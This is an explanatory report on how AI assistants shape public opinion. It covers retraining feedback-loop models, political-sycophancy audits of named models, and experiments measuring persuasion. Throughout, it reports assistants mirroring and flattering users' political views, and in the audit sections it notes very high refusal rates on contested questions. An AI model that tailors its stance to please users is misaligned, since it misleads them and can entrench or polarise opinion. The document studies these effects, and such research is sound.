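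| ρ | Final estimate, south relies on AI | Final estimate, north relies on AI | Helpful northern weight, south relies on AI | Helpful northern weight, north relies on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 560 | 459 | 17–42% | 70–89% |
| 0.9 | 538 | 484 | 35–64% | 60–82% |
| 0.99 | 508 | 498 | 52–76% | 56–78% |

At ρ = 0.5, proportional training data make the town's estimate worse in both cases, but in opposite directions. Southerners who rely on the assistant swap their own estimates for an answer based mostly on northern ones. When northerners rely on it instead, the southern estimates get too much weight. No single training weight helps in both cases at this ρ. At ρ = 0.9, only weights between 60% and 64% help in both, and at ρ = 0.99, only weights between 56% and 76% do.

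Slow retraining helps here because the model's assistant takes its first sample before anyone has talked. A slowly retrained assistant then works like a stored poll of independent estimates, while one retrained quickly keeps sampling a conversation that the north already dominates. This advantage would disappear if the first sample came from a town that had been arguing for years.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They look for training weights that would beat discussion alone at every level of segregation within a given range, and for every combination of reliance in the two groups. A range of such weights exists only when ρ is above a threshold. The threshold depends on the relative size of the groups and the range of segregation, but they prove that it is at least 0.5.

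The result depends on requiring one set of training weights to work everywhere. If a developer knows how segregated a town is and who relies on the assistant, some weights help at any speed. The test also includes extreme patterns of reliance like those in the table, and the problem would be easier if a developer could rule them out.

Giving the minority more weight reduces the error only at some levels of segregation. In one example, both districts have a reliance of 0.1, ρ is 0.5, and the north gets 40% of the training weight. When connections are ten times as likely within districts as between them, the town's error falls from 33 cars to 11. But when they are only 1.1 times as likely, the error rises from 2 to 12, and when they are 100 times as likely, it rises from 39 to 60. Giving the majority too much weight is worse, because when both districts have equal reliance, an assistant that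 gives the north more than 80% of the weight increases the error at every level of segregation.

It is hard to tell which side of the threshold real assistants are on, because the model's unit of time is a round of conversation. If people discuss a question once a week and a developer replaces its assistant twice a year, even a complete replacement averages about 4% a round, or ρ = 0.96, which is fairly slow. However, an assistant that searches the web can pick up last week's posts without retraining.

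### One global assistant or several local ones

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a single global aggregator with local ones, such as a community newspaper or a model trained on one profession's work. In this comparison, there are two groups and two topics, and each group has first-hand information about only one topic, different for each group. Each local aggregator learns only from the group that knows its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. They prove that local aggregators improve learning on both topics compared with discussion alone, however quickly the aggregators are retrained. If one global aggregator replaces them, learning gets worse on at least one topic.

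The proof compares the sum of the errors on the two topics. On each topic, the informed group starts at the correct answer, 1, and the other group starts at 0. The global aggregator treats both topics the same way, so if the northern topic ends at w, the southern topic ends at 1 − w. The errors are then 1 − w and w, which add up to 1. With local aggregators, they add up to less than 1, so the global aggregator must do worse on at least one topic. In the town above, discussion alone leaves errors of 0.22 on the northern topic and 0.78 on the southern one. If each group's reliance is 0.2 on its own aggregator and 0.1 on the other, local aggregators with ρ = 0.5 reduce the errors to 0.11 and 0.42.

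Much of this follows from the assumptions. In the model, people who know nothing about a topic hold a definite belief of 0, when in reality they might have no opinion and keep quiet. The global aggregator also can't give nurses more weight on medicine than on parking, though a single language model may well learn whom to trust on which subject. The theorem therefore counts against using one set of weights for every topic, and only indirectly against using one assistant for everybody.

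Having several assistants does not guarantee specialised knowledge either. According to *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026), models can diverge if users choose between them along political lines. Each model then learns from only part of the population, as a local aggregator does, but its users share a political outlook rather than expertise. This could produce two assistants that each reinforce the views of one political camp.

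### When errors grow and when they die out

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, ask whether errors grow or fade when an AI system retrains on a public that it has misinformed. They track the average size of people's errors, e, and the size of the AI's errors, q. With β for reliance and ρ for the share of its old errors that the AI keeps, their model is

e(t+1) = (1 − δ)[(1 − β)g e(t) + β(1 − κ)q(t)]

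q(t+1) = ρq(t) + (1 − ρ)e(t)

Here δ is the share of errors that people catch or forget, g is the factor by which human communication multiplies errors, for instance through resharing, and κ is the share of the AI's errors that a filter removes before they reach anyone. Errors die out if

(1 − δ)[(1 − β)g + β(1 − κ)] < 1

and can grow without limit if the left-hand side is above 1.

Suppose people catch 20% of errors and resharing multiplies the rest by 1.5. Without AI, errors grow by 20% a round. If people take 60% of their information from an unfiltered AI system, the left-hand side drops to 0.96 and errors slowly fade, because resharing affects less of what people hear.

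Bos and Bosi conclude that a society that is stable without AI needs stronger filtering as it relies more on AI, but their own condition does not support this. If errors die out without AI and people catch at least some of them, the left-hand side of the condition stays below 1 at every level of reliance, so the minimum filtering needed is always zero. In this model, retraining cannot by itself push a stable society into runaway error, which requires that people already amplify errors faster than they catch them.

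Retraining can even reduce errors. With g = 1.1, δ = 0.2 and β = 0.3, an unfiltered AI system that never updates leaves people with a permanent error 0.625 times as large as its own. If it retrains on the opinions of those people, who have caught some of its mistakes, its errors and theirs eventually disappear.

The speed of retraining does not appear in the condition, so it affects only how long errors take to grow or fade. Segregation doesn't change the condition either, but it lets errors persist within groups. This doesn't contradict Acemoglu and colleagues' result on speed, because they measure where a consensus ends up. Bos and Bosi measure only the size of errors, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel out in their model.

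### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) make the stronger prediction that the loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that are hard to change with new evidence. In their mathematical model, users privately measure an unknown quantity, and an assistant combines their beliefs and reports the result to them. Users treat the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their opinions, so they count those opinions twice.

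Whether beliefs lock in depends on the product of three numbers: how many users there are, how much the assistant trusts each of them, and how much each of them trusts the assistant. A trust of 1 means treating the other's belief as being as reliable as one's own. If the product is above 1, the assistant and its users keep making each other more confident, and the group settles on a false value. With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 if both kinds of trust are just above 0.1.

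That low threshold depends on the assumption that the assistant becomes more confident with every user it hears from. If it instead gave each of the 100 users a trust of 1/100, beliefs would lock in only if users trusted the assistant more than they trusted themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows.

They also ran simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano model played 100 people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the simulated people consulted an authority, played by the same model, that had read all their statements. On every topic, their opinions converged towards one end of a scale from 0 to 1, at around 0.1 or 0.9. In a debate about the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, two camps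 with a combined average of about 0.5 became a single group near 0.9 after 200 rounds.

Averaging with equal weights would have left that group near 0.5, so double counting opinions cannot explain where it ended up. The extra shift probably came from the language model, either when it was playing the authority or when it was playing the people who listened to the authority. Real people might not respond the same way.

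### The evidence from ChatGPT conversations

To test the loop on real users, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a separate website over about a year. Language models extracted the concepts in each conversation, and the researchers arranged these in a tree from specific to general. Their main measure of diversity is higher when two randomly chosen concepts share only a very broad category rather than a narrow one. The main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

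They reasoned that if the loop exists, users' concepts should start to narrow faster whenever a version trained on newer human data replaces an older one. They looked for a sudden change in the slope of the trend at three such dates. On the main measure, all three changes were downward and statistically significant. However, the change at the last GPT-3.5 update was not significant in four of the five alternative analyses.

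The other tests gave weaker support. Over the whole period, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users individually, controlling for language, time and other factors. Among these users, version updates were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of those results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

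The kinks have several other possible explanations. The method assumes that other influences change smoothly over time, but a new version can immediately attract different users and make new tasks possible. Following individuals deals with the first problem but not the second, since the same person may use the new version for different work. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occur.

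The new versions may also have influenced users without learning from them. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reports that research most consistently identifies post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, as the main cause of narrow output. If a new version gave narrower answers, users might ask narrower follow-up questions. This one-way influence would produce the same kinks.

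The researchers also did not observe what OpenAI trained each version on. Judging by the version names, the first GPT-3.5 update came only three and a half months after its predecessor. In that time, people would have had to change their opinions and write them down, and OpenAI would have had to collect the text and train on it.

Even if confirmed, a narrowing of concepts would be evidence of homogenization but not of consensus, since people who disagree can write about the same things. It would also apply only to what people bring up with a chatbot, which may differ from what they discuss elsewhere.

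*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) is the nearest thing to an independent check. It compared a larger version of WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, but it studied how people use chatbots and did not repeat the diversity test. The two groups of users differed so much that the study warns against generalising from WildChat to the average user. It also found that individuals' habits tended to persist, even as the population as a whole shifted towards the behaviour of its most active users. A trend in pooled conversations can therefore come from a change in who is writing the messages, even when few individuals have changed their habits.

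### How real training differs from the models

As in the models, real training data overrepresent some people, developers retrain repeatedly, and users may not realise that an answer echoes opinions like their own. But the models leave out the older text and newly collected human work that developers can mix into each training set. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) shows that a relatively small amount of high-quality real data stabilises repeated retraining, even when most of the data come from earlier models. If a tenth of each training set comes from an unchanging source and the rest reproduces the previous model, the model's distance from that source shrinks by 10% with each round. Such a source anchors the assistant as first opinions anchor people. It also passes on its bias, so stable training does not necessarily make the assistant accurate or neutral.

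An assistant trained on user ratings also differs from Acemoglu and colleagues' aggregator because it learns which answers people liked rather than what they believe. People may prefer answers that agree with them, so the assistant could learn to mirror each user. Its response slope m would then rise while its neutral point ν stayed the same. Neither Acemoglu and colleagues' model nor Bos and Bosi's allows for this, because both give every user the same output at any one time.

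*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) compares shared with personal adaptation in writing style rather than opinion. It simulated 100 authors who wrote with an assistant's help over 200 steps. Diversity fell faster and further when a shared model kept updating on what they wrote. The final diversity score was 0.171 when updates followed each author's own writing and 0.057 when they followed the population's. If opinions behave the same way, personal adaptation would preserve disagreement that a shared model would reduce, but each user would also hear less that challenged them.

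Developers can also train an assistant not to follow public opinion, for example by having it present both sides of any contested question. If that training works, the assistant's stance stays the same from one version to the next, and the earlier models with a fixed neutral point describe it better than any of the models with a feedback loop.

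## Testing how an assistant answers people with different views

The models so far assume values for the response slope m and the neutral point ν. An auditor can estimate both for a deployed assistant by having scripted users with different opinions ask it the same question and then scoring the answers. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 such conversations with six assistants, using scripted users who were identical except for their political views. The design comes from research on discrimination, in which employers receive job applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

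### Issues, reference positions and users

An assistant may mirror users on one issue and not on another, so an audit needs to cover several kinds of issues. Timoneda chose two contested questions (abortion and Catalan independence), two with widely accepted answers (climate change and the moral status of Nazism), and one trivial question (pineapple on pizza).

Each of the first four had a reference position on a scale from 0 to 10, fixed before the data were collected. It was 4 to 6 for the contested questions and 10 for the other two, where 10 meant the scientific consensus or clear condemnation. A reference position is the auditor's judgement of what a good answer would be, while ν describes the answers the assistant gives. For the street closure, the average opinion in a survey of residents would be a useful reference, because the assistant will tend to pull the town's average from that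 value towards ν.

The pizza question serves as a control. All six assistants shifted their answers toward the user's view on it, with response slopes from 0.34 for Mistral Small 3.2 to 0.87 for Grok 4.3. An assistant that gives everyone the same answer about climate change is therefore able to mirror users, and presumably its training or instructions stop it from doing so on that topic.

On most topics, Timoneda's users held one of five positions, from strongly on one side, through undecided, to strongly on the other. Their scripts differed only in the views expressed. To estimate a slope, the auditor also needs a number for each user's opinion. The auditor can take opening messages from survey respondents who have rated the issue on the same scale, or have independent readers rate where the writer of each message stands. Some opening messages should request tasks, such as drafting a letter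 to the council, because Botas and colleagues found steeper slopes for tasks than for conversation.

### Stated, implied and remembered views

Users can reveal their politics with a label ("as a conservative"), through the opinions they express, or in earlier conversations the assistant has stored. An audit should test each of these separately. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates labels from opinions, and Timoneda reports that the two shift answers through separate channels. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models and found that a stated ideology changed their answers far more than indirect signals such as the user's age or education.

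Timoneda's users did not state their party. They greeted the assistant, explained why the topic was on their mind and described their views over several turns. After the test questions, they asked the assistant to place them on a scale from 0 to 10. On the three topics with five kinds of user, all six assistants put the users in the right order. This check matters because an assistant that gives everyone the same answer may be resisting their opinions or may not have noticed them.

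To test remembered views, *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) placed political personas in ChatGPT's custom instructions and memory. Jain et al. (2025) instead used real histories from 38 people, who made an average of 90 queries each to GPT-4.1 Mini over two weeks. The researchers then used these conversations as context for new answers. With this context, the model mirrored people's political views more, but only when it could infer them accurately. Memory may therefore raise the slope for someone who often discusses politics but have little effect for someone who mostly asks about recipes. A forecast for a whole town needs to weight the three conditions by how often each occurs there.

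### Conversations and scores

After the introductory turns, Timoneda's users asked a plain question, such as "So should abortion be legal?", and then pressed twice for a direct answer without hinting at which one they wanted. Each combination of assistant, topic and user had 50 conversations. Two AI judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, classified each answer as taking a position, asserting one side as fact or refusing to give a view. They then scored the stance of every answer that wasn't a refusal.

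Auditors should report refusals separately from scored answers. If they score every refusal as 5, like a balanced answer, an assistant that never answers gets the same score as one that is always balanced. On abortion, GPT-5.5 refused 7% of the time, while the other five assistants refused 76% to 100% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its answers to everyone else.

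An assistant can also reveal its stance before it refuses to state it. DeepSeek V4 Flash declined about three quarters of the direct questions on abortion, but only after replying to users' descriptions of their views. By the last of those replies, its average stance was 2.9 with strongly conservative users and 6.9 with strongly liberal ones, on a scale where 10 means that abortion should be legal in all cases.

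The balance of arguments also needs a separate score, because an assistant may decline to take sides on the street closure and still list five arguments for it and one against. Evaluators could detect this by counting the arguments on each side and having readers rate their strength.

### A fit with invented scores

Suppose scripted users at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 ask an assistant about the closure. The stance scores in this table are invented.

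| User's opinion (x) | Assistant's average stance (invented) | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 9 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

The users average 5 and the stances average 5.6. To find the slope, multiply each user's distance from 5 by the matching stance's distance from 5.6, and add up the products, which gives 16. Then divide by the sum of the users' squared distances from 5, which is 40. The slope m is 0.4. The neutral point is

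ν = (average stance − m × average opinion) / (1 − m) = (5.6 − 2) / 0.6 = 6

With λ = 0.5, these values would leave 62.5% of the original spread and move an average opinion of 5 to about 5.4.

With only five averages, the 95% interval for m runs from about 0.29 to 0.51. A real audit should fit the line to individual conversations and treat answers from the same conversation as a cluster, because they resemble each other. The estimate of ν becomes unreliable as m approaches 1. If the judges scored every answer 0.3 points too high, the estimate would be 0.5 points too high here, but 3 points too high if m were 0.9.

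The auditor should also plot the averages to see whether a straight line fits. When DeepSeek took a position on abortion, it gave liberal answers to everyone except strong conservatives, for whom its answers averaged 0.1. If the five kinds of user are evenly spaced along the scale, DeepSeek's stance changed about twice as fast as the user's opinion between moderate and strong conservatives. Its answers could push apart two conservatives who differed only slightly. These results rest on the minority of questions that DeepSeek answered.

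GPT-5.5 answered often enough for a more reliable estimate. Its average stance on abortion was 4.8 with strongly conservative users and 8.4 with strongly liberal ones. If those users are at 0 and 10 on the scale, the slope is between 0.3 and 0.4 and the neutral point is about 7.5. If they are at 1 and 9, the slope is 0.45 and the neutral point is 7.9.

### Evidence that assistants follow the user

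Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, found that five early chatbots agreed with users' opinions about three times as often as they disagreed. But the slope can't be calculated from agreement rates. An assistant could agree with users at 1 and 9 by conveying 3 and 7, which would draw them together, or by conveying 0 and 10, which would push them apart.

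Soares, Almeida and colleagues at the University of Campinas in Brazil measured how far models' answers move with the user's stated politics in *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, published in Scientific Reports in May 2026. They tested 21 models on 56 pairs of opposing statements about Brazilian politics. The instructions either gave no information about the user or described the user as identifying with the left or the right. Each model rated each statement on a five-point scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). The position score for a pair is the rating of the right-wing statement minus the rating of the left-wing one, so a model that agrees with the right-wing statement (+1) and disagrees with the left-wing one (−1) scores +2. Averages can range from −4 to +4.

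*Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026) reports that all 21 models shifted towards the user's side across 47,376 responses. Without information about the user, 20 models scored left of zero, but most scored right of zero when the user was right-wing. Google's Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano were among the models that shifted most, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B shifted least. Model size did not explain these differences. The shifts were large on the economy and public security, and smaller on corruption and democratic institutions.

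The study shows that the slope is above 0 in this setting, but not whether it is above 1, because the labels "left" and "right" don't give users' positions on the scale. Suppose a model's answers score −1 for left-wing users and +1 for right-wing users. If the users' own answers would score −2 and +2, the slope is 0.5 and the model moves their views closer together. If they would score −0.5 and +0.5, the slope is 2 and the model moves them further apart. Giving the same statements to Brazilian voters would show whether the slope is above 1.

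### Evidence that assistants pull people inwards

In March 2026 the Financial Times published an analysis by John Burn-Murdoch headlined *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) notes that it drew on the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. Simulated users, some with opinions based on the survey, discussed policy questions with several chatbots. Burn-Murdoch concluded that chatbots nudge people away from extreme positions, whereas social media over-represents the radical left and right. Grok was centre-right, while ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek were centre-left.

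James Rosen-Birch criticised Burn-Murdoch's method in UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final opinion by giving 80% of the weight to the starting opinion and 20% to the chatbot's response. Rosen-Birch argued that the study cited for this weighting tested chatbots instructed to persuade people, and so can't justify a 20% shift in ordinary use. He also objected that the simulated users were language models themselves and that the analysis did not account for sycophancy.

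The 20% weight on the assistant's response affects how much opinions converge, but whether they converge depends on the slope of the response function. If that function is a straight line with slope m, a user's new distance from ν is 0.8 + 0.2m times the original distance. That is 80% of the original distance at m = 0, 90% at m = 0.5 and 100% at m = 1. If the simulated users told the chatbots what they thought, the analysis would also capture sycophancy, because any mirroring would show up in the responses.

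Simulating users is a more serious weakness, since real people may express their views more bluntly or argue for longer. The comparison with social media is also uneven, because the opinions of people who post don't show how much their posts change readers' views.

### How both findings can hold

An assistant both mirrors its users and moderates their views whenever the slope of its stance against theirs is between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5's answers on abortion differed by 3.6 points between users at 0 and 10, so the Campinas researchers would call it a chameleon. But the user at 0 heard a stance of 4.8 and the user at 10 heard 8.4, both closer to the middle of the scale than the user's own view, so Burn-Murdoch would count it as a moderating influence. With λ = 0.5 and a slope of 0.36, the spread of opinion would fall to 61% of its original size.

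However, with a neutral point of 7.5, the conservative user is pulled three times as strongly as the liberal one, and the average opinion of a population centred on 5 would rise to about 6. People's opinions would be closer together, but also closer to where one side started.

An assistant need not pull everyone inward. When Grok 4.3 took a position on abortion, its average stance was 0.07 with strongly conservative users and 4.05 with strongly liberal ones. An assistant that answered this way would leave strongly conservative users almost where they were and draw strongly liberal users towards them. Grok 4.3 refused 85% of the time, though, so its averages are less certain than GPT-5.5's.

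### Conflicting results about left and right

Audits disagree about which side assistants accommodate more. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models on questions from American surveys. On the 500 questions that divide the parties most, 70–77% of the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'. The share fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. On the study's main measure, the conservative label shifted answers eight times as far as the progressive one. Most of the Campinas models also shifted further for right-wing users.

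By contrast, *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) found models more receptive to left-leaning users. The Decoder reported that in OpenAI's own test, strongly liberal prompts triggered more bias than conservative ones.

One straight line can produce both patterns. For example, on a scale where 10 is the most liberal position, an assistant with m = 0.5 and ν = 7 gives a user at 10 an answer of 8.5 and a user at 0 an answer of 3.5. The first answer is 1.5 points from the user's position and the second is 3.5 points away, so the assistant agrees more closely with the liberal. If the assistant assumes that anyone who reveals nothing is at 8, it gives them 7.5. Compared with that answer, a liberal label moves its stance by 1 point and a conservative label moves it by 4.

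Törnberg and Schimmel found some evidence of such an assumption. When the models were asked to describe the person behind an unlabelled survey question, 94% of their responses named a researcher, pollster or academic. 75% of the time, the models also identified the answer Democrats prefer as the one this person wanted. The assumption may be weaker in ordinary conversation. GPT-5.5's answers on abortion averaged 6.8 for users who had revealed nothing, which is what the line fitted earlier predicts for a user at 5.5. Either way, the auditor shouldn't enter anonymous users into the fit as if they were at the midpoint.

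### The companies' own tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) presents a test with about 500 prompts, written with five political slants. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*, the test scores answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (heavily biased) on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing the model's own political opinions, covering one side better than the other, and refusing without good reason. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the answers. GPT-5 showed less bias than the earlier models GPT-4o and o3.

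Anthropic's test, from November 2025, uses pairs of prompts that request opposite positions on the same topic. It scores whether the model handles the two requests equally well, and also checks whether the model presents opposing perspectives or refuses to answer. Fortune (2025) reported even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of political bias or way to measure it (Axios, *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, 2025).

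Neither test estimates a response slope. An assistant could score 100% for even-handedness by writing equally strong cases for the closure when a supporter asks and against it when an opponent asks. If the users take those cases as the assistant's advice, its slope is 1 or more. An assistant that gives both users the same balanced summary could also score 100%, with a slope of 0. OpenAI's score for amplifying the user's view is closer to an estimate of the slope, because it should rise when the slope exceeds 1. But it rates bias and doesn't measure the distance between the user's position and the assistant's.

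### Advertising and the reward for accuracy

Even if today's slopes are below 1, commercial pressure could raise them. Brady and Finkel argue that it will in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, an opinion piece from June 2026. OpenAI began showing advertisements to ChatGPT's free users early in 2026, and within six weeks they were earning revenue at a rate of more than $100 million a year. OpenAI says that advertisements don't influence the answers. Brady and Finkel reply that the danger is the incentive to keep people talking, which favours flattery over challenge. They argue that Facebook never set out to polarize anyone either. They add that the encouraging experiments, in which chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories, used chatbots designed to challenge people with evidence.

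Some expect companies to be rewarded for accuracy, because people use the same assistant for politics, work and medical questions and will leave one that tells them whatever they want to hear. Companies also risk embarrassment, since users can publish a bad answer. Timoneda's results on climate change fit this argument. Four of the six assistants gave strong sceptics and strong believers almost the same answer, within 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. But Grok 4.3 moved further from the scientific consensus with sceptics, so the reward for accuracy has not been enough to make all assistants behave the same way.

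The argument from accuracy is also weaker for questions of value. No fact determines whether shops or clean air should matter more to the town, so users can't catch the assistant in an error. They also can't easily tell whether it is mirroring their views, because, as Timoneda points out, users in private conversations don't see what it tells others. Brady and Finkel's concern is therefore most plausible for contested political questions. But flattery alone would not necessarily push the slope past 1, where polarization would begin. Repeated audits of the free and paid versions of the same assistant would show whether advertising is moving it toward that point.

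### How an audit can mislead

Single-turn prompts can miss mirroring that builds up over a conversation. With strongly conservative users, Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at the midpoint on abortion through three descriptions of their views, then moved to 3.0 in its fourth reply. A one-turn test would have recorded no mirroring. Timoneda also cites work in which sustained argument produced two to three times as much sycophancy as a direct question. The Campinas study and both companies' tests use single-turn prompts.

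Forced-choice questionnaires remove the option of refusing or giving a mixed answer. Gemma 3 27B was among the models that shifted most in Campinas, where it had to choose one of five responses. In Timoneda's open conversations, the newer Gemma 4 31B refused all 900 questions about abortion. The models and topics differ, so the format may not fully explain the difference in results. But Timoneda also cites a study in which most models leaned left on questionnaires yet voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums.

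Few people state their ideology to an assistant as explicitly as test scripts do. The Campinas team put the user's ideology in the system prompt, the standing instructions that normally come from a developer, and a model might treat such a note as a request to write for that audience. *GermanPartiesQA* argues that when models adjust to political personas in role-play, this is evidence of steerability rather than sycophancy. An audit with explicit labels may therefore overestimate how much answers change with the views of ordinary users.

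Automated graders make errors that affect the fit. If a grader pulled every score a fifth of the way towards 5, the invented assistant's slope of 0.4 would appear as 0.32 and its neutral point as 5.7. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when GPT-5 regraded 250 prompts, it disagreed most with Anthropic's own Claude grader over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed even though one response did not fulfil the request. Timoneda's two judges agreed on 94% of classifications, but they could still share a bias. A human coder's scores were within one point of theirs 78% of the time.

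An audit also goes out of date when the developer updates the model. Timoneda compared saved Grok 3 conversations about abortion from February 2026 with Grok 4.3 conversations from July. With refusals scored as 5, the average stance barely changed, from 5.1 to 4.7. Among answers that took a position, Grok 3's averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3's answers still matched conservative users' views, but those it gave strongly liberal users scored between 3.9 and 4.7. Grok 3 was no longer available by July, so the comparison required the saved conversations.

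## Measuring how far a conversation moves people

An audit can show that an assistant conveys 4 to one resident and 7.2 to another, but the effect on the town depends on how far each resident's opinion moves in response. To measure this, researchers have to ask people their opinions, randomly assign their conversation partners, and then ask again.

### Four groups to compare

Suppose researchers ask several hundred residents about the street closure and record whether each one leans for or against it. They then randomly assign each resident to talk to an ordinary assistant, a version altered to be more agreeable, another resident, or nobody. The numbers in this table are invented.

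| Group | Gap between supporters and opponents, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary assistant | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| More agreeable assistant | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Another resident | 4.0 | 3.4 |

The gap shrinks by 0.2 points even without a conversation, because of measurement error, so the ordinary assistant narrowed it by 0.6 points rather than 0.8. The more agreeable assistant narrowed it by only 0.1 points, and talking to another resident narrowed it by 0.4. Dividing the gap after talking to the ordinary assistant (3.2) by the gap without a conversation (3.8) gives 0.84, an estimate of k, the fraction of people's original distance that remains after they consult the assistant. Most published experiments lack at least one of these four groups, which explains several of their apparent disagreements.

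Researchers need to record each person's leaning before the conversation, since the conversation may change who counts as a supporter. They usually ask the same question again afterwards. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) did this with three policy questions in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, following recent advice on method in political science.

A complete analysis reports the average, the gap between the two sides and the overall spread, because each can change without the others.

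### An agreeable assistant that drew choices together

Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* used three of the four groups, omitting the one with a human partner. In March 2026, 1,510 Americans each completed ten of 30 decision tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, investing, estimating a tax bill, and rating a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. The tasks came from an earlier project, so the researchers couldn't pick tasks likely to produce a particular result.

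For each of ten tasks, participants read about the task and said which of two directions they were leaning in. In three or four of the tasks, they then made a final decision right away. In the others, they first talked to an ordinary assistant or to a version with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Both versions used either GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. The suggested opening message included the participant's leaning, and the average conversation took three minutes.

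The ordinary assistant was clearly sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it, and in each of the 30 tasks it agreed with and flattered participants on average. Yet it narrowed the gap between people who leaned towards higher choices and people who leaned towards lower ones by 0.22 standard deviations. The first group chose 0.11 lower than they would have without the assistant, and the second chose 0.10 higher (figures are rounded). The average choice hardly changed.

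Without a conversation, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations, so the assistant removed about a fifth of it. The effect on overall spread is smaller. If half the participants lean each way and the spread within each side stays the same, the standard deviation of all choices falls by about 5%. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that when most people lean the same way, the gap and the overall spread can change in opposite directions.

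The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks. The narrowing was significant at the 10% level in ten of them, whereas chance would produce about three significant changes across all 30 tasks, counting both narrowing and widening. The only widening that was marginally significant was in how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. Three tasks offered only two choices, which can exaggerate convergence because anyone who changes their answer must move to the other choice. When the researchers replaced those choices with how certain participants were about them, the overall effect fell to 0.13 standard deviations.

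The more sycophantic version raised the share of supporting arguments from 62% to 77%. With this version, the gap narrowed by only 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The added sycophancy therefore cancelled the convergence but did not widen the gap.

Few researchers had expected this result. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. 85% correctly predicted that the assistant would be sycophantic, and 82% predicted that a sycophantic assistant would polarize choices. Only six predicted both that the assistant would draw choices together and that more sycophancy would weaken this effect.

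### Why information can outweigh flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann think the assistant's information outweighed its flattery. People who lean one way have probably neglected some considerations on the other side, so arguments against their view are more likely to be new to them.

The model used earlier for Ana and her friends shows how this could work. In that model, a person's opinion is 5 plus the number of arguments they know in favour, minus the number they know against. Suppose a resident knows four arguments for the closure and none against, so her opinion is 9. An assistant gives her five arguments for it and three against, about the proportion in the experiment. She already knew four of the five, so she learns one new argument in favour and three against, and her opinion falls to 7. If a more sycophantic assistant gives her six for and two against, including the four she already knew,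 she learns two of each and stays at 9.

Several other results fit this explanation. On tasks with a correct answer, participants who had used the ordinary assistant made errors that were 0.12 standard deviations smaller. If the conversations had merely added noise to people's decisions, the errors should have grown. The share of supporting arguments also predicted the effect on choices better than flattery did. If flattery had backfired by making people suspicious, the more sycophantic version should have narrowed the gap further, but it didn't. The effect was also no larger in tasks where people spent longer deciding, so extra thinking time doesn't explain it.

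However, participants also became more certain of their decisions, by 0.14 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer and 0.12 on the rest. The more sycophantic assistant increased certainty more and accuracy less, although the difference in accuracy was not always significant. Participants may therefore have developed a milder form of the false confidence that Batista and Griffiths found in their number puzzle. Their results also suggest that an assistant's information helps only when it goes beyond the user's own guess.

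The experiment also allows a rough check on the model's parameters. A fifth of the gap closed, so k is about 0.79. If the ordinary assistant's slope was 0, λ must have been 0.79, and if the slope was 0.7, λ was about 0.53. The earlier examples used λ = 0.5, which makes people somewhat easier to move than they were in these three-minute conversations. For any ordinary slope between 0 and 0.7, the more sycophantic version would need a slope of around 0.9 to produce its result, slightly below the point where polarization begins.

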